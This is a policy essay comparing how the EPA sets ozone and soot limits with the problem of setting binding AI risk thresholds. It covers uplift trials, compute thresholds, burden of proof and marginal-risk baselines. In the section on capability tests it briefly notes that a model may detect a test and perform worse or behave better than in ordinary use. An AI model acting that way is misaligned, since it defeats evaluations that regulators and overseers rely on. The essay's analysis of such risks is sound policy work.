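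That same day, President George W. Bush concluded that the secondary standard should be the same as the primary one. Johnson signed a rule to that effect on 12 March. EPA wrote in the rule that its decision "also reflects the view of the Administration", but that Johnson's reasons rested on the evidence before the agency. His main argument was that a seasonal limit at the lenient end of the proposed range would add protection in almost no counties with monitors. He acknowledged that monitors were scarce in rural areas, where much of the vegetation grows.

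The Congressional Research Service doubted that the choice was Johnson's, concluding from the administrative record that the White House had partly dictated the new standards "over the objections of EPA". It also found that the budget office had written the sentence crediting the policy to "the Administrator's judgment". The dates and the talking points fit that account better than the one in the rule, and a court later sent the secondary standard back to EPA for a better explanation. The episode shows that a president could overrule the agency, though on a limit with little practical force, because secondary standards have no deadline and no area had ever faced penalties for violating one alone.

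### From Obama's halt to the current review

The next intervention concerned the health limit as well. Lisa Jackson, President Obama's EPA Administrator, reopened Johnson's decisions. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2010) proposed replacing both standards and moving the primary limit into the range CASAC had recommended. Jackson sent a final draft to the White House in 2011. On 2 September Obama asked her to withdraw it, and she did.

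Obama said that he wanted to reduce regulatory burdens and uncertainty while the economy recovered. He also said that states should not have to start work on a standard that EPA would soon reconsider, since the agency was already preparing its next regular review, due in 2013. The second reason had some force, but EPA did not finish that review until October 2015, when it lowered both standards to 0.070 ppm, the top of the range that the panel had recommended before the 2008 decision. The halt had left the weaker limit in place for four more years. EPA's official timeline lists no ozone decision between 2008 and 2015 and does not mention the halt.

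EPA kept the ozone limit at 0.070 in December 2020, during President Trump's first term. *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone*, a timeline by Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, records that in February 2020 CASAC had advised keeping that limit. By then the committee's membership had changed and EPA had dispensed with the usual specialist panel. EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler told CASAC's chair that many of the committee's more substantial comments on the science assessment would have to wait for the next review, because he intended to meet his 2020 deadline.

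Under President Biden, EPA announced in October 2021 that it would reconsider that decision. This time the staff and the committee disagreed. In March 2023 the staff again recommended keeping 0.070. In June a majority of CASAC, which now had new members, recommended 0.055 to 0.060 and criticised the staff for relying too heavily on laboratory studies and exposure estimates. *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers* (Reilly, 2025) reports that only one member opposed tightening the limit.

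Both committees worked largely from the same science assessment, which EPA completed in 2020. In 2023 the members wanted the agency to make more use of population studies. But the advice changed mostly because different people were weighing the evidence, and new evidence played only a small part. Experts narrow the range of limits that an Administrator can easily defend, but that range depends partly on which experts the Administrator appoints.

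In August 2023 the Biden EPA started a new full review without adopting or formally rejecting the committee's range, which left the 0.070 limit in force. Environmental advocates objected in a press release, *EPA Pulls Plug on Smog Standards Reevaluation, Provoking Outcry* (Common Dreams), that any stronger limit would now take effect only in the early 2030s. The official schedule supports their complaint, since the agency expects to complete the review in 2030 (Reilly, 2025, *EPA sets 2030 completion date for ozone standards review*).

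The committee changed again in March 2026, when President Trump's current Administrator, Lee Zeldin, named a chair and six new members to advise on whether to keep or revise the standards, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026). The majority that recommended 0.055 to 0.060 will therefore not advise on the next decision.

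The party in power explains less of this history than one might expect. A Republican administration tightened the ozone limit in 2008, although by less than its advisers wanted. Obama stopped one reduction in the limit, and his EPA later made another. Biden's EPA left in place a limit that nearly all its outside advisers considered too weak. Delay was easier for both parties because an Administrator who rejects CASAC's advice must explain why, and starting another review can postpone that explanation for years.

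### The case for a political choice

Studies of ozone cannot identify a single correct limit. In the 2008 review, the estimated risk fell gradually as the limit became stricter, with no clear stopping point. Choosing among 0.075, 0.070 and 0.060 parts per million therefore means deciding how much illness to accept and how far to act on doubtful evidence. EPA calls these decisions "largely public health and public welfare policy judgments".

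That is the main reason to give the choice to a political appointee. Lung specialists know far more than the Administrator about what ozone does, but their training gives them no special right to decide how cautious the country should be. Voters can remove a president whose appointee has chosen badly, but they cannot remove CASAC's members. On this view, even direct intervention by the president is legitimate, since the president is the only person in the process elected by the whole country.

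The complaint is that this defence overlooks Congress, whose members are also elected. Congress assigned the judgement to the Administrator and restricted the reasons that could count. Obama halted the 2011 rule openly, fourteen months before an election, so voters had a fair chance to hold him responsible. But the Administrator could not lawfully have chosen a weaker limit to help the economy. Obama avoided a direct conflict with that restriction because he was postponing an optional reconsideration rather than setting a limit, but this distinction made no difference to air quality.

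Johnson signed the 2008 rule, which gave his reasons, but the White House had settled the form of the secondary standard. Readers could learn this because EPA mentioned the memoranda and the president's conclusion in the published rule. Without that disclosure, voters would have judged Johnson for the White House's decision.

Elections also give voters little control over a specific limit. Few people choose a president because of an ozone limit, and the children most at risk cannot vote. Reviews often outlast the administrations that begin them. The review that ended in 2008 started under President Clinton, and if the current one finishes on schedule, the president who takes office in January 2029 will inherit a decision from a process that Biden's EPA began.

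Electoral accountability is therefore a good reason to let an appointee choose within the range the evidence leaves open, but not to let a president substitute considerations that Congress excluded. Much of the day-to-day constraint on appointees comes from having to publish their reasons. Johnson had to put in writing his view that 2% and 5% of asthmatic children were not appreciably different, so anyone can dispute it.

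## Can AI risk be measured well enough for a binding limit?

Johnson's critics could dispute his judgement about the 2% and the 5% because EPA had produced both figures. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and this is the strongest objection to a binding threshold. If officials can't measure a risk, a legal limit on it will be either ineffective or arbitrary. Current estimates of AI risk are indeed poor, but the objection also assumes that established limits rest on measurements everyone accepts, which isn't true of the limit on soot.

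### What the soot limit rests on

In 2024 EPA lowered its annual limit on fine particles, or soot, from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre of air. That number depends on several choices about measurement. The indicator is PM2.5, the total mass of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. EPA (2025) defines that size partly by what a sampling device lets through. Officials average the readings over each year and combine three years of averages. In the reference method, a filter collects particles for 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs it before and after. Agencies may use another kind of monitor only if EPA has approved it as equivalent.

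PM2.5 is a stand-in for harm, because soot is a mixture and a microgram counts the same whatever it contains. The limit makes sense because population studies have linked PM2.5 to actual harm by comparing illness and death among people who breathed different concentrations.

Even so, agencies disagree about how much soot is in the air. Since 2017 many of them have used a Teledyne monitor that estimates the mass of particles from how they scatter light. It costs less than filters and reports continuously, and by 2023 nearly 400 were in service. But it overestimates the mass, by about 20% in early reports and by more in wildfire smoke, according to the NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026), a complaint to EPA from a group of manufacturers and mining companies.

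EPA approved a correction from Teledyne in April 2023 and applied it to past readings in May 2024 (EPA, 2024). Georgia's air regulator then compared corrected readings with filter measurements at the same sites, using 68,096 pairs from 217 sites across the country. In a letter to EPA, Georgia EPD (2026) reported that readings at many sites were still more than 10% too high. Multiplying every raw reading by about 0.81 instead left only a few sites off by more than 10%.

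An error of 10% matters when an area is close to the limit. Where filters would measure 8.5 µg/m³, a monitor that reads 10% high shows 9.35, and the area fails. E&E News reported EPA's estimate that the correction would change readings at most sites by less than 1 µg/m³, which could still bring some areas into compliance. Factories in areas that fail face tighter rules, so the manufacturers have an interest in finding the monitors faulty. But state regulators found the same bias. AAPCA's *RFC 26002* (2026), a letter from an association of state and local air agencies, describes members discarding Teledyne readings and switching to other instruments.

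Some errors may instead understate pollution. EPA's inspector general (EPA OIG, 2025) warned that local agencies could switch monitors off on days when they expect high pollution, and that EPA lacks the capacity to notice. Of the sites it analyzed where the air was worse while the monitor was off, 18% would change from passing to failing if the missing pollution were counted.

The dispute was still open on 30 October 2026, when a regional council urged EPA to resolve the Teledyne bias before deciding which areas violate the limit, according to Targeted News Service. A federal court has ordered EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026).

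Georgia also argues in its letter that monitors should match the filters researchers used in the health studies, even if those filters read low. If the filters read 10% low when researchers measured the harm, the limit came out 10% low as well, and the two errors cancel as long as everyone keeps using the same kind of filter. Consistency therefore matters more than accuracy when measuring against a binding limit. An AI limit could work the same way if testers repeated exactly the test that earlier research had linked to harm, but so far they have very little such research to match.

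### The AI counterparts

| | Soot | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mass of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across | Score on a set of tasks |
| Conditions | Annual average, over three years | Time, tools and number of tries, which vary between testers |
| Level | 9.0 µg/m³ | Usually a description in words |
| Instrument | Weighed filter, or an approved equivalent | No official reference test |
| Link to harm | Population studies | Uplift studies, expert estimates and risk models |

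Capability tests are the closest thing AI has to a monitor. Two common tests of hacking ability are Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Testers can easily repeat either one, but a low score may reflect the tester's lack of skill, because the same model might do better with more time, better tools or better instructions. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

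A model may also detect signs of a test and perform worse, or behave better, than it would in ordinary use. Soot doesn't react to being measured, so the nearest equivalent is the inspector general's worry about monitors that work properly but are off on the dirtiest days. Testers can make their tasks more like real work, or train a model on them to bring out its full ability, but neither method proves that no gap remains between tests and ordinary use.

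### Do good test scores help people do harm?

Uplift studies address the next link by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

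Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This doesn't rule out an effect, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured AI. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

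*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect for biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four test sets that experts had taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so studies of novices can understate how much a model could help a more skilful user.

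The two ranges do not overlap, but the studies don't contradict each other, because one measured answers on a screen and the other measured whether people could keep cells alive and assemble DNA correctly. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at teaching manual technique. An official who relied on the computer study would credit AI with about three times the effect found in the laboratory. Even the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a lab, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

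Neither study is precise enough for the limit in the opening example, which allowed a model to add 2 in a million to the chance of success per attempt. If an attacker without AI succeeds 1 time in 100,000, a model reaches that limit when it multiplies the chance of success by 1.2. Hong's group estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Their result is consistent with a model that slightly hinders attackers and with one that adds almost seven times the allowed risk. A trial with similar completion rates would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a multiplier of 1.2, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

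### Expert estimates and risk models

When trials are too small to be informative or too dangerous to run, analysts ask experts to estimate the risk. Hong's trial offers a rare check on such estimates. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Both predictions were higher than the actual completion rates.

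*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses expert estimates to build nine risk models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. It applies the four-factor method described earlier to estimate each scenario's yearly loss in dollars without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with AI able to solve all the tasks in the paper's two tests.

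The work was slow. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, required about 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented specialists, and one human expert checked their figures for implausible values.

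The best AI of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also traced part of the fall to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so even the direction of change in those two scenarios may be an artefact of the method.

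Both groups estimated the increase in risk for the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' figures were higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the exercise did show where the two groups disagreed. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated experts' estimates were as much as 70% lower. More capability tests would do little to settle those questions, but police records and insurance claims might help more.

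Analysts can at least check their cybercrime models against recorded incidents eventually. There are no such records for AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties, and agreement among experts would not show that they were right. As described earlier, Anterola's group gave up on producing a number for biological weapons because it lacked evidence.

### Why the laws count computation

Legislators have instead based thresholds on training computation, which, as Rijo explains, is easy to count and hard to fake. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the authorities within two weeks. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above that threshold. Far fewer were above the 10^26 threshold that California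 and New York use.

Training compute can be measured accurately, but nobody has established how it relates to harm. A compute threshold also becomes less meaningful every year as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, they become three times as efficient. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a new model with that ability would fall below California's threshold. The count also leaves out improvements after training, since better tools or more time to work on a problem can make the same model more capable. And, as noted earlier, a small model can be more dangerous than a much larger one.

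These flaws are tolerable as long as the line is only used to decide which developers have extra duties. A misclassified company then does some unnecessary work or skips work it should have done. If a law used the same line to forbid releases, it would block harmless models and allow dangerous ones, with no evidence that the line marked an unacceptable risk.

### Who must prove what

Regulators can act before measurements are precise if the law states who loses when the evidence is unclear. Air quality law already does this for individual readings. Once EPA has approved a type of monitor, its readings count unless an agency has grounds under federal quality rules to invalidate them. Oregon officials found that their Teledyne monitors read 20% to 70% higher than other instruments beside them. According to regional air agencies' comments cited by the NR3 Coalition, the officials still had to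 accept the inflated figure for the town of Klamath Falls. This hurt the town, but such defaults let EPA make decisions while the technical argument continues.

For AI, who bears the burden of proof could matter as much as the limit itself. Suppose a law barred any model that more than doubled a novice's chance of completing the three core tasks in Hong's trial. The estimated multiplier was 1.32, but the range went up to 2.35. If the regulator had to prove a violation, the models would pass, because the best estimate is well below 2. If the developers had to prove compliance with 95% confidence, the models would probably fail on the same evidence, because values above 2 remain plausible.

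The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A company has a reason to pay for a larger trial if it must prove its model safe, but to run a small one or none if it benefits from doubt. This favours putting the burden on developers, who also have the models and the money to test them.

Developers could fairly reply that a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban. With a limit of 1.2 and trials that need 10,000 people, even a harmless model could not pass. The law would therefore have to specify which test counts and how much confidence it requires, and officials would have to check that a safe model could pass. They would also need to decide how large a buffer to leave for measurement error.

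A binding limit seems achievable for capability thresholds. The law could require a developer to show that its model fails a specified set of tasks under the regulator's conditions, or that its safeguards withstand a specified attack. Such a rule could be binding now, although regulators would still have to judge how the tasks relate to real harm. Assigning the burden of proof helps much less with a numerical risk threshold. If estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of ten, whether a model meets the threshold depends mainly on whose estimate the law accepts.

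### Where the comparison with air breaks down

The rarity of catastrophic harm is the most serious difference, because better instruments would not remove it. Soot harms people every year, so if the soot limit is too loose, researchers can find the extra illness and EPA can tighten the limit. A mass-casualty attack with AI might never happen, and a quiet period would reveal little about the danger. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit in the worked example, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without an attack. Officials therefore can't rely on experience to correct a limit that is too loose.

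AI models change so quickly that evidence about their risks soon goes out of date. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. By then, Murray's team had published work using a newer Claude model than any in the trial. EPA was still facing complaints about the Teledyne monitor ten years after approving it in 2016, but the monitor was measuring the same pollutant throughout. A binding limit on AI risk would need tests that regulators can repeat on each new model within weeks, which rules out most large trials as a condition of release.

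Air regulators also have much better access to the evidence. State and local agencies run the monitors, and when Georgia doubted the Teledyne readings, it could compare them with filters at the same sites. At first it could check everything except the correction formula, which EPA treated as Teledyne's confidential business information and published only after public comments had closed. For an unreleased AI model, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, as Anthropic did in 2026. A law can do more about access than about rarity or speed, because it can give outside testers the right to run their own tests on the model before release.

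## Where should a limit stop if no level is harmless?

Even perfect measurements would not show where to set a limit. Suppose researchers knew that each microgram of soot per cubic metre causes 100 deaths a year in some city, at every concentration down to zero. Lowering the limit from 12 to 9 would save 300 lives a year, and lowering it from 9 to 6 would save another 300. The evidence supports both reductions equally and gives no reason to stop before zero, which no city can reach while people drive cars and light fires.

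Regulators call soot and ozone non-threshold pollutants because nobody knows of a concentration below which they are harmless. ("Threshold" here means a fact about the human body, unlike a risk threshold, which people choose.) If a pollutant does have a harmless level, officials can find it and set the limit somewhat lower for safety. According to *The EPA's Risky Reasoning* (Coglianese and Marchant, 2004), Congress wrote the Clean Air Act with that easier case in mind. The Senate's 1970 report on the bill described the goal as "an absence of adverse effects" in sensitive groups such as people with asthma. Only a limit of zero could ensure that for ozone or soot, and Congress has never rewritten the Act's test for setting limits.

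### "How tall? How heavy?"

In July 1997 the EPA tightened the ozone limit to 0.08 parts per million (ppm) and set its first limits on fine particles, at 15 µg/m³ averaged over a year and 65 µg/m³ over a day. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), a divided D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had chosen its numbers without the "intelligible principle" that the Constitution requires when Congress gives an agency such power.

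EPA had considered how severe the health effects were, how certain they were and how many people they reached. The judges thought these factors sensible but incomplete. They wrote that if Congress told EPA to select "big guys", and EPA announced that it would go by height and weight without giving a cut-off, a reasonable person would respond, "How tall? How heavy?"

EPA faced this difficulty when it defended its ozone limit. The agency preferred 0.08 to 0.09 because fewer people would suffer serious effects, but the same was true of 0.07 compared with 0.08, so it needed another reason to stop at 0.08. It argued that the best-established effects were temporary and that the more serious ones became less certain at lower levels. The judges took this to mean only that less ozone does less harm. EPA cited the consensus of its advisory committee, CASAC, against going below 0.08, but the committee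 had given no specific reasons. It also objected that 0.07 was closer to the peaks that sometimes occur naturally, but 0.08 was likewise closer to them than 0.09.

EPA's arguments could justify a limit at any level. It defended some of its reductions by saying that harm was "possible, but not certain", which could equally justify a limit of zero. Its reasons for not going lower could have justified a limit that allowed air only slightly cleaner than London's "Killer Fog" of 1952, which is believed to have caused 4,000 extra deaths in a week.

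The court left the Act in place and told EPA to find its own principle. It suggested a common unit of harm that would combine the number of people affected, the severity of the effect and its probability. It cited a possible model from Oregon, which had ranked medical treatments for its poorer residents by how much healthy life each added per dollar. A common unit would have let EPA compare ozone with soot, but the agency would still have had to decide how many units to accept. Oregon's method also relied on prices, and the court's own precedents barred EPA from considering costs, the most obvious basis for a stopping rule.

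### What the Supreme Court left open

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling on the missing principle, and no justice dissented. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the word "requisite", meaning neither more nor less strict than necessary, gave EPA enough guidance. Congress did not have to supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. The Court had previously upheld laws that told officials to act in the "public interest" or to recover "excess profits", and it had found only two statutes too vague, both in 1935. It also rejected the lower court's remedy. If Congress had given EPA too much power, the agency could not fix that by limiting its own discretion, because choosing the limits would be a use of the same power.

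*Whitman* therefore settled that the Administrator may choose the number, but it did not settle how to choose it. Scalia described the task as finding the highest concentration that "the public health can tolerate" and then reducing it for safety. That method works for a pollutant with a harmless level. For ozone and soot, he accepted that EPA might have to make judgements of degree, but said little more about them. EPA cannot derive a number from the word "necessary" until someone decides how much protection is needed. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought the Court should admit that EPA was exercising "legislative power", and the ozone record supports his view.

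The Court was much firmer about costs. Industry argued that "requisite" and "adequate margin" left room to consider them. Scalia answered that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Other parts of the Act expressly tell regulators to consider costs, for example when they set emission limits for cars, so he refused to read the same permission into vague words here. He conceded that a very expensive limit could damage health by closing industries and impoverishing workers. But Congress had foreseen this and dealt with it elsewhere, by allowing some deadline extensions and letting states consider costs when they decide who must cut pollution. Scalia added that a court could cancel the standard if anyone proved that EPA was secretly weighing costs.

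Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but gave reasons that are more useful for writing a new law. He thought regulators should normally consider all of a rule's serious harmful effects, and that courts should read unclear statutes as allowing this. He made an exception for air quality because Congress in 1970 wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology. One senator had warned that the Act's required 90% cut in car emissions could destroy the car industry, but the catalytic converter made large reductions possible without that happening. Breyer noted that the cost of technology that doesn't exist yet is speculative, and that disputes about it can delay a limit for a long time.

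Breyer also came closest to proposing a stopping rule. "Safe" does not mean free of risk, he wrote, and people call football equipment safe though they would never accept the same level of risk from drinking water. The Administrator can therefore consider how much risk of a particular kind the public ordinarily tolerates. She can also reject a limit that would do more harm to health than good. Public tolerance gives officials a reference point outside the pollution data, but a loose one, because it varies so much between activities. It would be harder to apply to AI-assisted attacks, which the public has had little chance to get used to.

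A differently worded law can require regulators to consider costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a section of the Act that let EPA regulate power plants' toxic emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". Scalia, again writing for the Court, held that "appropriate" required at least some attention to cost, since it would hardly be rational to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars' worth of benefits. He distinguished the air quality standards, for which Congress had expressly made public health the test, and the D.C. Circuit relied on that distinction when it reaffirmed the bar on considering costs in June 2026. Legislators who write a threshold for AI should decide whether costs count, because otherwise a court may decide for them by interpreting a word such as "appropriate".

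### Did the bar keep costs out?

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1995) argued that when a statute tells agencies to find a scientific answer that doesn't exist, they present policy choices as science so that they don't have to answer for them. Sometimes they do this without noticing, but she gives the 1979 ozone limit as an example of a deliberate charade.

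EPA's scientists could not agree on a number, and the defensible options ran from 0.08 to 0.25 ppm. Administrator Douglas Costle chose 0.12, which Wagner describes as essentially a compromise between public health and the White House's worries about the economy. He reportedly postponed a press conference to look at more economic data. In an interview two years later, he said that people could have argued against any number he picked, and that the choice "was a value judgment". But in the published rule, EPA credited the number to "informed scientific judgment", giving fifteen pages of scientific justification and covering the economic impact in four sentences.

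This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from Costle himself. It also suggests that the ban on considering costs had a perverse effect, since costs apparently influenced the number anyway but the public could not see how much. EPA was already telling the public that the Act excluded costs, and Wagner allows that its lawyers may therefore have advised it to give only scientific reasons.

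Her description fits later decisions less well. In 2008 Stephen Johnson openly called his ozone limit a policy judgement, yet the White House had partly dictated the accompanying welfare limit. An agency can therefore admit that it is making a judgement but leave unclear whose judgement it is. Wagner proposes making agencies separate science from policy and having courts check the division, which would do more to reveal that a judgement was made than to identify who made it.

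In a related complaint about the 1997 limits, Coglianese and Marchant argued that Browner's slogan, "listen to the science", let EPA change its reasons whenever convenient. In 1979 the agency had counted breathing problems as harmful "even when reversible". To defend the 1997 limit, it borrowed an argument from David Tatel, the dissenting judge in the 1999 case, that 0.08 ppm was a natural place to stop because the effects below it were "transient and reversible". But most of the effects EPA had used to justify lowering the limit to 0.08 ppm were temporary too.

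Their best evidence comes from comparing the two pollutants. EPA valued the health benefits of its new ozone limit at $60 million and assumed it would prevent no deaths. At the same time, it refused to lower the daily soot limit from 65 to 50 µg/m³, though it expected that change to bring $1.6 billion in benefits from reduced illness alone. Its analysis also indicated that a stricter daily limit would save about 860 more lives a year in Los Angeles and Philadelphia. EPA called the evidence for going further too uncertain, although that evidence came from the same studies the agency had used to justify the limit it chose.

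The longer version of Coglianese and Marchant's article, *Shifting Sands* (2004), discloses that Marchant represented the trucking associations early in the litigation and that both men wrote a brief to the Supreme Court for a group of scientists and scholars. The figures they use are EPA's own, however, and the soot figures support a stricter limit than the truckers wanted. EPA could reply that it expected the annual soot limit to provide most of the protection. That makes the comparison less damning, but it does not explain why 860 deaths in two cities mattered less than $60 million worth of breathing problems. A court could at least require EPA to explain such a difference without setting the limit itself. They concluded that Congress would probably have to amend the Act before EPA could give coherent reasons.

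Two other law professors, Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, argued in 2014 that ignoring costs often led EPA to set weaker air quality limits than cost-benefit analysis would support, although people often assume it makes limits stricter. An official with no rule for stopping may stop early to avoid looking extreme, while an economist would keep tightening the limit as long as each further reduction was worth more than it cost. Livermore and Revesz proposed using cost-benefit analysis as a minimum, so that EPA could set stricter limits to protect health but not weaker ones.

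The 1997 daily soot limit seems to fit their argument. At $5 million per life, roughly the value EPA used then, 860 deaths a year come to $4.3 billion, not counting illness. The 1997 ozone limit points the other way, since $60 million would hardly cover the cost of cleaning up the air in dozens of cities. Whether cost-benefit analysis favours a stricter limit therefore depends on the pollutant and on which harms researchers can already count. By 2008, EPA did expect a tighter ozone limit to prevent deaths. For AI, the worst harms are the hardest to estimate, and an analysis that left them out would make almost any limit look too strict.

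Regulators can also avoid deciding how much harm is acceptable by requiring polluters to achieve whatever the best available equipment can. The Center for Progressive Reform's *If Not Science, Then What* favours moving towards these technology-based standards. They are also faster to write. Wagner reports that technology-based approaches produced about three times as many final standards for toxic substances as science-based laws did over the same length of time. The equivalent for AI would be to require every developer to use the best known safeguards. This would be a useful minimum, but it would permit a model whose dangers no known safeguard can contain.

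Canada tried to separate the health evidence from judgements about feasibility. A 1992 review suggested that many pollutants had no harmless level, and in 2000 the government adopted a framework with two numbers for each pollutant. The reference level is the concentration above which researchers have demonstrated harm, while the air quality objective also takes technical feasibility into account. Comparing the two shows how far feasibility has moved the official goal from the health evidence. But the federal government did not formally convert its older objectives to this system, and each province could decide whether to make the objectives enforceable. The design is more transparent than the American one, but it never faced the same pressure, because companies have little reason to fight objectives where they are not enforceable.

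### Uplift and the moving baseline

How much AI helps an attacker is also a matter of degree. A search engine helps a little, a good model helps more, and the danger doesn't begin at any obvious level of ability. Companies' frameworks use words such as "severe" without measuring them, so the D.C. Circuit's question about "big guys" applies equally to them. Unlike the companies, an EPA Administrator has to publish a number and defend it in court.

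Developers can make the problem look easier by counting only the marginal risk over a chosen baseline. This makes sense if anyone can already download an equally capable model, because withholding another one protects almost nobody. But when the baseline includes competitors' models, commercial pressure affects the threshold, because a rival's release makes it more expensive for a company to hold back and also reduces the marginal risk of going ahead.

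Some frameworks provide for this explicitly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of the protocols in its framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. As noted earlier, Anthropic's promise of a delay depends on its having a clear lead over competitors.

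OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions of the three, and it rightly refers to overall risk. But it doesn't specify how large an increase counts as meaningful, and OpenAI would make that judgement after the rival's release had already raised the risk.

An example with hypothetical numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 10 in 10,000 in January. A release is acceptable if it adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to that chance, the same allowance as in the opening example. Over the year, several companies make twelve releases, and each adds 0.9 in 10,000.

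| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack (per 10,000) | Added by the latest release | Added since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 20.8 | 0.9 | 10.8 |

If each company compares its model with those already available, all twelve releases pass and the risk more than doubles, even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake. If the baseline stays fixed at its January level, the second release fails.

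Expectations about rivals can make the increase much more sudden. Suppose two companies have similar models, and releasing either one without safeguards would add 5 in 10,000 to the risk. Once one is available, the other would add only 0.5 in 10,000. Under today's baseline, neither company may release first. But if each expects the other to release and includes that model in its baseline, both calculate an increase of 0.5 and both release. The total rises by 5.5 in 10,000, more than five times the allowance. Koessler and her co-authors warned about this recklessness.

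The calculation also treats the rival's model as permanent, which is reasonable if people have already downloaded it. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, but this helps much less if a second company has relaxed its safeguards in the meantime.

American air quality law also uses increments, but it caps the total as well. In areas with clean air, new sources of certain pollutants may together add only a set amount to a baseline tied to a particular date, and they may not push pollution above the national limit. A factory owner cannot justify the factory's soot by pointing out that the one next door emits just as much. An AI law could likewise fix a baseline for risk and cap the total.

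A single company would find it very hard to cap total risk. It cannot control the total, and if it applied a cap alone, it might have to stop because of its rivals' releases while they carried on. Nobody can yet estimate the total well, either. Marginal risk is therefore a defensible test for a company acting alone. Legislators have less reason to adopt it because they can bind every developer in their jurisdiction at once, although models from abroad would still limit what they could achieve.

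### Should the benefits count?

The best argument for counting benefits is that the public should know why a limit is set where it is. If every level above zero does some harm, an official who sets a limit above zero must have some reason besides harm. Costle's case suggests that forbidding officials to consider that reason may only lead them to hide it. With AI, some of the benefits are lives saved. An ability that could help someone make a pathogen might also help researchers develop a vaccine, so a threshold that blocked the model could cause more deaths than it prevented.

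A health-only test can allow for part of this argument. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit told EPA that it could not ignore the possible health benefits of ozone, which is said to help prevent skin cancer and cataracts by blocking ultraviolet light. The same court refused to let EPA consider the health effects of unemployment caused by the limits, because those came from the cost of compliance and not from the pollutant. Officials setting a threshold for AI could similarly count the lives a model was likely to save but not the revenue its developer would lose. This distinction would be harder to make than for ozone, since nearly every commercial use of AI has some indirect effect on someone's health.

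International risk management standards differ on the same issue. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that treats opportunities as part of risk, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals only with preventing harm. They prioritize Guide 51 for frontier AI because the main purpose is to protect human life. A company that uses ISO 31000's broader definition can follow a respected standard and still accept more danger in return for a larger opportunity.

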